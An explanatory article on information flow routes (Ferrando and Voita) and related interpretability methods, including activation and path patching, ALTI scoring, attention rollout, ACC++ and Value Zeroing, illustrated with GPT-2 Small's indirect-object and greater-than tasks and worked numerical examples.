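# Information flow routes: tracing which paths inside a language model carry a prediction

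## Transformers, circuits and activation patching

Information flow routes are a method for finding which parts of a language model's computation carried a particular prediction. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced the method. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a much-studied example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary".

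The correct answer is "Mary" because the first clause names two people and the other one appears again as the giver, so the drink goes to her. Nobody programmed that rule into GPT-2 Small, and the same network has to continue every other kind of text. Some of its parts must have carried the answer from the word "Mary" near the start of the sentence to the prediction at the end, and most of the rest presumably contributed little. Activation patching is the established way to tell these parts apart, and information flow routes are easiest to understand as a reaction to it.

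### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of less common ones. For example, "Mary" is one token, and "1732" is split into "17" and "32". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each position's vector is the start of its residual stream, a running vector that the rest of the network adds to.

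The additions come in layers. GPT-2 Small has twelve, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Information moves between positions only in the attention blocks, each of which has twelve attention heads that run in parallel. For a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, uses them to form a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. So a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" when the model is at the final "to" can bring information about Mary to the position where the model makes its prediction. A feed-forward block updates each position's vector using only that vector.

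Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the whole process as one sum. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, it comes to this for each position:

final vector = initial vector + (attention₁ + feed-forward₁) + … + (attention₁₂ + feed-forward₁₂)

The final vector is a sum, so one can divide it into shares, even though its terms are not independent. Each block computes its output from what the earlier blocks have added.

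At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their tokens' probabilities. Researchers use this difference to measure how much more likely the model makes "Mary" than "John".

### Two test prompts

The Mary and John sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only words that are a single token. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a logit that was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35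 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences.

That figure compares only the two names, and the correct name's probability averaged 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the same task is only 79.7%, probably because the model sometimes gives another word a higher probability than either name.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, supplied the other standard test. Their prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They varied the noun ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage"), the century and the start year. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 encodes as a single token, because the token "17" is never followed by the token "00" in ordinary text.

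Hanna and colleagues added up the probability of all years after the start year and subtracted the probability of all other years, because a task with many right answers has no single logit gap to measure. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

### Circuits and how patching finds them

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. We can draw it as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim performs a particular task. For example, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI.

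Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which must account for a dataset of similar prompts, from circuits for a single input. The IOI circuit is of the first kind. Information flow routes start from a single input, but one can extract them for many sentences and count which heads recur.

The usual tool for finding a circuit is activation patching. An activation is any intermediate result inside the model, such as the vector that one head adds at one position. Patching replaces it with the value it has on another input. On the Mary and John sentence it goes like this:

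1. Run the model on the sentence itself, the base input, and record the logit gap between "Mary" and "John".
2. Write a contrastive template, an altered prompt that lacks the feature under study. For IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence and put three unrelated names in it, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing marks either Alice or Bob as the answer. Run the model on this prompt and store its activations.
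3. Run the model on the base input again, but at one chosen component, say a head in the tenth layer at the final "to", overwrite the activation with the stored one. Everything after that point recomputes from the altered value.
4. Compare the new logit gap with the old one, then repeat for the next component, and average over many sentences.

If the gap collapses, the head's output carried something that the base sentence has and the altered one lacks, and the prediction depended on it. In Ferrando and Voita's notation the measured effect is

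f(x) − f(x | do(fᶜ(x) = fᶜ(x̃)))

where x is the base input, x̃ is the altered one, f is the model's output and fᶜ is the output of component c. The "do" comes from the theory of causation and means that the experimenter sets the value by force.

The choice of altered prompt matters more than it may seem. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several alterations of an IOI sentence, each of which brings out something different. Carried over to the present example, where the names run "Mary and John … John", they look like this:

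| Names in the altered sentence | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, who stands second | The recipient's name and position together |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, who stands first, as Mary did | The recipient's name, but not the position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Parts that depend on the repetition |
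| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names are new and none repeats | All parts that matter for the task |

Activation patching does not detect what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with the person, but not a component that only registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

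The steps above put altered activations into the base run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary. In denoising, the experimenter instead runs the altered prompt, inserts one activation from the base run and checks whether the original behaviour returns. This tests whether that activation is sufficient.

Noising and denoising can give very different results. Suppose two heads must both work for the answer to appear. Noising either one destroys the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still altered. If either head is enough by itself, noising one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer, so denoising finds both.

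### Path patching

Overwriting a head's output changes the input to every later component. A large effect on the prediction could therefore be direct or come through later components. Path patching restricts the change to one connection.

Hanna and colleagues illustrate path patching with the feed-forward block of layer 10, the second-to-last layer (numbering starts at 0). The block's output goes into the residual stream, which feeds both layer 11 and the final logits. For the altered input, they changed the start year from 1732 to 1701, so that a component that normally makes years above 32 more likely would do the same for years above 1 instead. Ordinary patching would pass the block's altered output to both layer 11 and the logits. Path patching passes it only to the logits, while layer 11 still receives the original output. If the predicted years shift, the block contributes directly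 to the prediction.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, need four forward passes to test one connection from a sending head to a receiver. The first two record the activations on the altered sentence and on the base sentence. The third runs the base sentence with the sender set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records the receiver's resulting input. In the fourth, they replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, recompute everything after it, and measure the logit gap. Feed-forward blocks are recomputed in the third pass, so "direct" means "through no other attention head". Hanna and colleagues use the word more strictly, also excluding paths through intervening feed-forward blocks.

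The extra work of path patching is worthwhile when ordinary patching gives the same result for two different circuits. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, component A influences C, with B in between. A may act on C only through B, or it may act on C directly while B also receives A's output and boosts or dampens the signal. Path patching can test whether the direct connection exists.

### Attribution instead of intervention

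Both kinds of patching are interventions that change the computation to measure the effect on the output. Attribution calculates each part's share of the credit for the output without changing the computation.

Attribution measures how much each component contributed to a sum, while an intervention tests how the rest of the network responds when that sum changes. Suppose one component sends 6 to some point in the network and another sends 4, for a total of 10. Attribution gives the first 60% of the credit and the second 40%, without running the model again. An intervention might replace the 6 with 1, reducing the sum to 5. If the next step depends only on whether the sum is above zero, the output stays the same, even though the component's share was 60%. If it depends on whether the sum is at least 8, replacing either number with 1 changes the output, despite their different shares.

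Attribution takes less computation than intervention, which requires a separate forward pass for every component, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). A common, faster substitute for intervention estimates effects from gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes inside the model), but the same paper warns that these estimates can approximate the true causal effects badly. Ferrando and Voita's attribution uses no gradients, so that warning does not apply to it, but the shares it assigns can still differ from causal effects.

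Ferrando, at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, did the work during an internship at Meta AI, where Voita was a researcher. Their preprint appeared in early 2024, and they published the paper that November at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They proposed to treat the forward pass as a graph and trace it back from the prediction towards the input, keeping at each step only the edges that contribute a large enough share of what they feed into. The remaining paths are the information flow routes. They compute all the shares from a single forward pass on one prompt.

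"Information Flow Routes" raises three objections to patching. One is that it relies on templates. Researchers have to write the base and contrastive sentences by hand, the results vary with the sentences they choose, and the analysis covers only sentences that fit the template. Heimersheim and Nanda would grant that the results depend on the prompt, but they count this as an advantage because it lets the researcher pick one aspect of a task and hold the others fixed. That seems right for a well-defined task like IOI. The objection is much stronger for ordinary text, where a sentence from a news article has no obvious counterpart to patch from.

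Critics also object to the number of forward passes that patching requires. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, so there are more than 11,000 pairs where one component can feed a later one, even without distinguishing token positions. Wang and colleagues kept the search manageable by working back from the logits one step at a time, but the number of candidates grows quickly in larger models.

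The remaining criticism is that interventions can trigger self-repair. When an intervention disables one component, later components can partly compensate, which makes the disabled component look less important than it was. A method that doesn't intervene can't trigger self-repair, but it also doesn't involve testing the results by changing anything in the model.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models by outside researchers, used both path patching and information flow routes. They welcomed not having to construct matched pairs of contrastive prompts for information flow routes, but found that without these pairs the method tends to include more generic components and produce larger circuits.

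## Splitting the model's computation into a graph

Ferrando and Voita represent the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are the successive states of the residual stream. The edges are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which carry information from one state to the next. Most researchers who look for circuits treat the heads and blocks as nodes instead.

### Nodes and edges

Each token position has one node for its starting vector and two more for each layer, one for the vector after the attention block adds to it and one for the vector after the feed-forward block adds to it. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, or 15 with the start-of-text marker that researchers often put in front. With the marker, its graph in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, has 15 starting nodes and 12 × 2 × 15 = 360 others.

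If x is a position's vector on entering a layer, xᴬ its vector after attention and x′ its vector after the whole layer, then

xᴬ = x + attention(x and all earlier positions)

x′ = xᴬ + feed-forward(xᴬ)

Two edges run from xᴬ to x′. The feed-forward edge carries the block's output, and the residual edge carries xᴬ unchanged. Another residual edge runs from x to xᴬ. The remaining edges into xᴬ are attention edges, one from each position up to and including the current one.

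Each attention edge consists of several sub-edges, one for each head in the block. Each token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it, so this 15-token prompt has 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 source-target pairs per head. With 12 layers of 12 heads, GPT-2 Small has 17,280 sub-edges on this prompt. Llama 2-7B, the Meta model on which Ferrando and Voita ran their larger experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 122,880 sub-edges. Residual and feed-forward edges add only three per position and layer, or 540 in GPT-2 Small. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so a 100-token prompt has 727,200 sub-edges in GPT-2 Small.

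The information flow graph lacks the direct edges between components that a circuit can have, such as one from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 10. Instead, the earlier head's output is added to everything else at that position, and the later head reads from the sum. The graph shows that one head wrote to a position and another later read from it, but not whether the second head used what the first one wrote.

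### Dividing a head's output among its sources

An attention head gives each source position j an attention weight α_j. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head multiplies each source vector by its value matrix W_V, which in GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 64, and then takes the weighted sum of the results. The model joins the outputs of the twelve heads end to end and multiplies the joined vector by the block's output matrix W_O.

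That last step looks as if it mixes the heads together, but it is possible to undo the mixing exactly. The first 64 rows of W_O only ever multiply the first head's numbers, the next 64 rows only the second head's, and so on. Cutting W_O into twelve strips, multiplying each head's result by its own strip and adding up gives the same answer. A head's value matrix and its strip then combine into a single matrix, W_OV = W_V W_O, where W_O now means the strip for that head. The head's output becomes

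Σ_j α_j f(x_j), with f(x_j) = x_j L W_OV

The sum runs over all source positions up to the target, x_j is the source's vector as it enters the layer, and L is layer normalisation. Each term α_j f(x_j) is one sub-edge. Adding the terms for all heads gives the attention block's output.

The formula omits the biases, which are learned constants that GPT-2 adds during its computation. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the biases contribute the same vector wherever the head attends, so that vector can't be attributed to any particular source token.

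Here is an invented head with three sources and vectors of only two numbers:

| Source | Weight α | Transformed vector f(x) | Contribution α·f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| Mary | 0.1 | (3, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| John | 0.1 | (2, −2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Sum | 1 | | (0.58, −0.1) |

The start marker gets 80% of the attention and contributes less than either name.

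### Making layer normalisation linear

Layer normalisation rescales each vector before the attention block reads it:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

μ is the mean of the vector's numbers, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, so applying them to a sum gives the same result as applying them to each part and adding the results. Dividing by σ is not linear, because σ depends on x.

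Ferrando and Voita hold σ constant at its value from the actual forward pass. This leaves multiplication by a fixed matrix, L, plus the constant β. Each source position has its own L because each has its own σ.

The split is exact for the original run but wrong for a changed input. For example, the vector (2, 4, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation σ of about 1.63, so without γ and β it normalises to about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Doubling the vector also doubles σ, so the result stays the same. If σ were frozen at 1.63, the result would double. L therefore cannot predict what the model would do if one contribution were missing.

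### From attention weights to weighted vectors

The idea of a graph over token positions is older than information flow routes. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) used one, with attention weights as edges, to estimate how much each input word mattered to a prediction. The weights in the upper layers alone are a poor guide to this, because by then every position's vector already mixes information from many words.

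Attention rollout averages the attention weights over all heads in a layer. To account for the residual connection, it replaces the resulting matrix W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents each position keeping its own vector. It then multiplies these matrices together, layer by layer. If the last position takes 0.6 of its information from position 5 in the second layer, and position 5 takes 0.5 of its information from "Mary" in the first, that path carries 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Adding up all such paths gives the total for "Mary".

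Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and attention rollout had 0.71. They also compared the scores with gradients on a model that classifies film reviews by sentiment, and no method had a correlation above 0.14.

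They tested only models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that in models such as GPT-2, where a position cannot attend to later ones, rollout would favour the first tokens unless corrected. Researchers still use rollout, but cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of propagation through attention, distinct from what happens to the model's internal vectors.

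Rollout relies on the assumptions that a large attention weight means a large contribution and that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. One group of researchers tested both assumptions and found them wrong.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rewriting of a head's output as a sum of terms α·f(x), and measured each term by its length. The paper applied this to BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, while changing those weights barely affected its predictions. The heads collected little from the separator because the large weights went with short vectors, as in the invented table above. For separator tokens, attention weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation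 of −0.69. BERT seems to attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. It also gives common words shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, a difference that the attention weights do not show.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the measurement to the residual connection and layer normalisation. They calculated how much of an attention block's output at a position comes from other positions rather than from that position's own earlier vector. The share was 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa, a related model. For BERT, attention weights alone give 97%, and rollout's equal split gives 49%. Multiplying the share each position keeps across BERT's twelve layers, as rollout does, leaves about 8% of its starting vector along the direct path, compared with 0.03% under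 rollout's split.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) combined these two lines of work before Ferrando began working on circuits. It kept the multiplication through layers but replaced the attention weights with scores for the weighted vectors, based on each vector's distance from the sum instead of its length. It added up all heads before scoring. Ferrando and Voita keep the distance-based score but drop the multiplication. They also score each head separately, so the graph can show which head made a connection, and they give the feed-forward block its own edge, which the earlier methods lacked.

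### What frozen attention weights leave out

Ferrando and Voita take the attention weights from the actual forward pass and treat them as constants, as they do with σ. The main limitation of this decomposition is that the graph shows what a head moved and from where, but not why the head attended there.

A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query, computed from the target's vector, with a key computed from each source's vector. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total, so small changes in the vectors can have large effects on the weights. Suppose a head at the final "to" gives "Mary" and "John" scores of 2 each and gives the other tokens almost no weight, so that both names get a weight of about 0.5. If an earlier head adds something to the vector at "to" that lowers John's score to −1, Mary's weight rises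 to about 0.95.

That earlier head determines which name the model copies, since without it the model would have copied both names equally. The information flow graph, however, scores that head only by its share of the vector at "to", which could be tiny. The head may still appear in the routes if its share is large, but the graph would not show that it mattered by influencing another head.

Freezing attention is common. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) freezes attention, normalisation and the feed-forward blocks when it computes its graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, also holds the attention weights constant and calls finding the causes of those weights a separate and harder problem.

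### Explaining where heads look: ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take on that problem with a method called ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication. Leaving aside some details of position and bias, a head's raw score for a target d and a source s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, with Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, turns this into

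score = Σ_k (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

Each k is one channel. It adds to the score when the target's vector has a component along u_k and the source's vector has a matching component along v_k. The number σ_k is the channel's strength and is unrelated to the standard deviation above. GPT-2 Small has 64 channels per head.

The vectors x_d and x_s are themselves sums of what earlier components wrote, so ACC++ can split each score further:

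1. Choose a head and a source-target pair to which it gives an unusually large weight, typically 1.5 to 2.5 times what equal attention would give.
2. Pair every earlier component with every channel. For a head in GPT-2 Small's tenth layer, that makes about 7,500 candidate signals.
3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, using gradients and taking into account that sources compete in the softmax.
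4. Remove the signals from the calculation in order of their estimated effect until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. ACC++ looks for them separately on the target's side and on the source's side.
5. Repeat for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue back towards the input.

The removals change only one head's attention calculation, so the method doesn't need to run the model again. Tracing must start from a chosen output, such as the logit of the right answer.

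The method assumes that the channels correspond to things the model represents. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that a few channels usually account for an attention score, and used them to trace the IOI task. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) further supports this assumption for cases where the model represents a feature as a direction, but it comes from the same group as ACC++.

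On IOI sentences, ACC++ produces graphs with an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 Small, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for the original ACC. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, the number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. The smaller graphs match published circuits about as well as the old ones did. The tracing only establishes that a signal causes a head to attend somewhere, which need not affect the answer. However, removing the selected signals changed the model's performance on IOI much more than removing random ones.

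Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal, and tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They acknowledge that the test is easy to pass, because it separates signals from noise without showing that a description is complete.

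Their most useful result for judging information flow routes is that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) finds the right name in different ways depending on the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of it. When the answer comes first, as in the Mary and John sentence, that signal would point to the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure. A graph with frozen attention shows head 9.9 copying the right name in both cases, but doesn't show that it found the name differently.

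In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to name order, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by the wording of the sentence. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with such groupings in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a patching method to extract 75 circuits for a copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but edges found with common words also worked for rare ones and vice versa, so the differences in structure did not reflect different computations. However, they did not examine signals within a component, and the difference in what head 9.9 receives is a difference in those signals. Franco and colleagues' explanation of that difference is plausible, but it relies on descriptions that a language model wrote.

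### The feed-forward block stays whole

Neither method analyzes the computation inside a feed-forward block. ACC++ can find that a feed-forward block wrote the signal that attracted a head's attention, but it does not trace what caused the block to write it. In the information flow graph, the feed-forward edge leads back to the vector the block received, and the trace continues through the parts that make up that vector. The largest parts may not be the ones the block responded to.

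A feed-forward block is difficult to split because it isn't linear. Its neurons may respond only to a combination of inputs, so its output doesn't divide into one term per input, unlike an attention head's output once the attention weights are fixed. Ferrando and Voita left the study of individual neurons to future work.

Keeping the feed-forward block whole also affects the comparison between edges. At the last position of a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, an attention block's update consists of 180 sub-edges, while a feed-forward block's update is a single edge. Ferrando and Voita found, as they expected, that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than individual attention heads. They suggest that the two could have different thresholds, but they did not try this.

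## Scoring how much each edge contributes

At every node of the information flow graph, several vectors add up to a single vector. To trace a prediction back, Ferrando and Voita need to score how much each vector contributed to the sum. They took their score from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), a method Ferrando and colleagues published in 2022 for models such as BERT. They say they chose it because it is simple and has worked in practice, for example in detecting made-up content in machine translations.

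### The formula

If a node's vector is y = z₁ + … + z_m, the score of each incoming vector is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (sum of the proximities of z₁ to z_m)

‖y‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of y, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ‖z − y‖₁ is the ℓ1 distance between z and y. If z equals the whole sum y, that distance is zero and z has the highest possible proximity, ‖y‖₁. The zero vector is at distance ‖y‖₁ and has zero proximity, so a vector counts as a contribution only if it is closer to the sum than the zero vector is.

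Take three made-up vectors, (4, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). They add up to y = (4, 4), and ‖y‖₁ is 8.

| Incoming vector | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (4, 1) | 0 + 3 = 3 | 5 | 0.625 |
| z₂ = (1, 2) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 | 0.375 |
| z₃ = (−1, 1) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 | 0 |

It is easier to see what the formula rewards one coordinate at a time. Suppose the sum is positive in some coordinate, with value y, and the incoming vector has value z there. The coordinate then adds to the proximity

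- z, if z lies between 0 and y
- z again, which is now a negative number, if z is below 0
- 2y − z, if z is above y.

At each coordinate, a vector gains points if its sign matches the sum's and loses points if its sign is opposite. Overshooting the sum also lowers the score. If the sum is 4, a contribution of 4 scores the full 4 points, a contribution of 7 scores only 1, and anything above 8 scores below 0. The same rules apply with the signs reversed when the sum is negative. When the sum is 0, any contribution lowers the score by its full size. The formula adds up the scores for all coordinates and replaces a negative total with 0.

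In the table, z₃ loses 1 point in the first coordinate and gains 1 in the second, so its score is 0. Kobayashi and colleagues had earlier scored vectors by their length, which would give z₃ about 18% of the credit.

For an attention block, y is the vector after the block adds its output, so importance is divided among the residual connection and the sub-edges of all heads. The importance of a whole attention edge is the sum of the importances of its sub-edges, plus that of the residual connection if the edge runs from a position to itself. For a feed-forward block, importance is divided only between the block and the residual connection.

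### Why distance, and why the ℓ1 norm

One reason Ferrando and colleagues give for their choice of score is that a vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. In the models they examined, the output vectors of an attention block nearly all point the same way, and two picked at random have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely directions match) near 1. The vectors that are summed to produce these outputs point in much more varied directions, especially in the early layers. Two contributions of equal length can therefore move the sum by very different amounts in its final direction.

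The second reason is that the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance, squares every difference, so the few coordinates in a transformer's vectors that take on very large values can determine the result almost entirely. Suppose the sum is (10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where one vector supplied the 10 and another supplied the five ones. Their importances are 0.67 and 0.33 with ℓ1, but 0.97 and 0.03 with ℓ2 in the same formula.

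The ℓ1 norm has its own drawback, since it depends on the choice of coordinate axes. For example, if the residual stream holds (5, 5) and a head adds the perpendicular vector (1, −1), the sum is (6, 4). Both (5, 5) and (6, 4) have an ℓ1 norm of 10, so the head's importance is zero. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the residual stream holds (7.07, 0), the head adds (0, 1.41), and the head's importance becomes 0.17, although the vectors' lengths and the angle between them are the same.

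When a vector has hundreds of coordinates, a small update in a direction unrelated to the rest of the vector will typically agree with the sum's sign in about half of them and disagree in the other half. Its gains and losses roughly cancel, so it scores close to zero for its size. The score therefore favours updates that reinforce what the vector already contains over updates that add something new. Experiments are needed to find out how often this matters in a real model.

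### Cancellation

The formula works less well when contributions oppose each other. Suppose, in a single dimension, that one component writes 10 and another writes −6, for a sum of 4. The first is at distance 6 from the sum and the second at distance 10. Both distances exceed 4, so both components have a proximity of zero, and their importances are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Yet both components matter, since the result would be −6 without the first and 10 without the second.

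A complete stalemate like this is unlikely with hundreds of coordinates, but a partial one is enough to remove a component from the routes. Suppose the vector before a feed-forward block is (5, 3) and the block adds (0, −3), leaving (5, 0). The block has erased whatever the second coordinate encoded. But the distance between the block's output and the sum is 8, more than the sum's norm of 5, so the block gets an importance of 0 and the residual connection gets 1. The routes would show the vector passing through the layer as if the block had done nothing.

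A component that only removes information can't score above zero, because every number it writes either has the opposite sign to what remains or goes into a coordinate that ends up at zero. To score above zero, it has to replace the old value with a large enough value of the opposite sign. If the old value is 3 and the component writes −5, the sum is −2 and the component still scores zero, because −5 is farther from −2 than zero is. If it writes −10, the sum is −7 and it scores 4.

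These numbers are made up and follow only from the formula, but real models do contain components that work against the rest of the model. For example, the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains heads that lower the correct name's logit. Whether the routes omit such a head depends on how well the rest of its output matches the sum.

### How well ALTI did on its own tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. On three of their datasets, the model had to classify reviews as positive or negative: short sentences (SST-2), film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (Yelp). For the fourth, they hid the verb in a Wikipedia sentence and had the model decide whether the verb was singular or plural.

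ALTI multiplies its single-layer scores across layers, as attention rollout does, to get one score per input token. In a complaint about a restaurant, the passages about bad food and stomach aches got high scores.

To check whether the high-scoring tokens really mattered to the model, Ferrando and colleagues deleted words and looked at the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. They used two established measures:

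- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in that probability after deleting the k% of tokens with the highest scores. A large drop means that the model needed those tokens.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop after deleting everything else. A small drop means that the high-scoring tokens were enough by themselves.

Each measure combines the drops for k = 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 into one score.

The main competitor was integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI beat it by an average of 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. These averages match their detailed results only for BERT's four datasets. The average gains over all 12 combinations of model and dataset are about 39% and 36%. The 58% also depends heavily on BERT's comprehensiveness score for Yelp, which was 0.111 with integrated gradients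 and 0.255 with ALTI. Elsewhere, the paper gives the ALTI score as 0.221, which would lower BERT's average gain to 51%.

Even so, ALTI had the best or tied-best score on both measures in all 12 combinations. Its scores also varied less than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models trained from different random starting values.

Ferrando and colleagues also replaced parts of the score to find out which ones mattered. The results below are averaged over the 12 combinations.

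| Score for each vector | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Distance from the sum, ℓ2 | 0.266 | 0.066 |
| Distance from the sum, ℓ1 | 0.295 | 0.054 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing length with distance. Using ℓ1 adds less, and hardly anything for BERT, whose vectors are less tightly bunched in one direction.

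These results support the score in the setting Ferrando and colleagues designed it for, but the routes use it in a rather different one. The tests used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which are encoders, so every position can attend to every other. The routes are traced in GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are decoders, so positions can attend only to themselves and earlier ones. The tests also deleted only input tokens, not heads or feed-forward blocks. Finally, they evaluated scores that ALTI had multiplied through all the layers, whereas Ferrando and Voita use each layer's scores separately to decide which edges to follow.

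ALTI also scores all heads together, so tests of ALTI can't show whether the score ranks individual heads correctly. Scoring heads separately can even change a position's total share of the credit. Suppose the residual connection contributes 6, and two heads reading from the same earlier position contribute 5 and −3, for a sum of 8. ALTI would combine the heads into a contribution of 2 and give that position 25% of the credit. If the heads are scored separately, the first scores 5 and the second scores 0, and the position's share rises to 45%.

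### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, tested single-layer scores directly. They also proposed an alternative called Value Zeroing, which measures what happens when a token's contribution is missing:

1. Choose a layer, a target position and a source token.
2. Replace the source's value vector (what the heads would copy from it) with zeros in every head of that layer. Leave the attention weights as they are.
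3. Recompute the target's vector at the end of the layer, including the effect of the feed-forward block.
4. Measure the cosine distance between the new vector and the original one. A larger distance means a larger contribution.

This is a small intervention confined to one layer. Because it removes the contribution and measures the difference, it can detect a contribution that erases part of the vector. In the earlier example, suppose that the (0, −3) came from an attention head reading from one source token. Without it, the vector would have been (5, 3) instead of (5, 0). The cosine distance between these two vectors, measured before the feed-forward block, is 0.14, while the ALTI score for the same contribution is zero.

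Mohebbi and colleagues compared the methods on sentences in which one word determines a grammatical choice. For example, in "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" makes the missing word "do" rather than "does". They measured how much of the score each method gave to the deciding word in each layer. They also trained a simple classifier to read singular or plural from the vector at the blank, and measured how well it did in each layer. If a method correctly identifies where the model uses the deciding word, the two measurements should rise and fall together.

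For BERT as originally trained, the rank correlation was 0.65 with Value Zeroing and −0.01 with ALTI's single-layer scores. After fine-tuning on the task, the correlations were 0.64 and −0.12. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that ALTI doesn't seem to give good scores for individual layers unless those scores are multiplied through the model. Information flow routes use the single-layer scores without multiplying them.

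The residual connection is probably a large part of the reason. The older score based on the length of weighted vectors had a correlation of 0.52 without the residual connection and −0.35 with it. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that the residual connection dominates scores of this kind, and that these scores don't account for the context from earlier layers already contained in the vector it carries. The second criticism applies less to the routes, because the trace can follow a residual edge down to earlier layers and find the heads that brought the context in.

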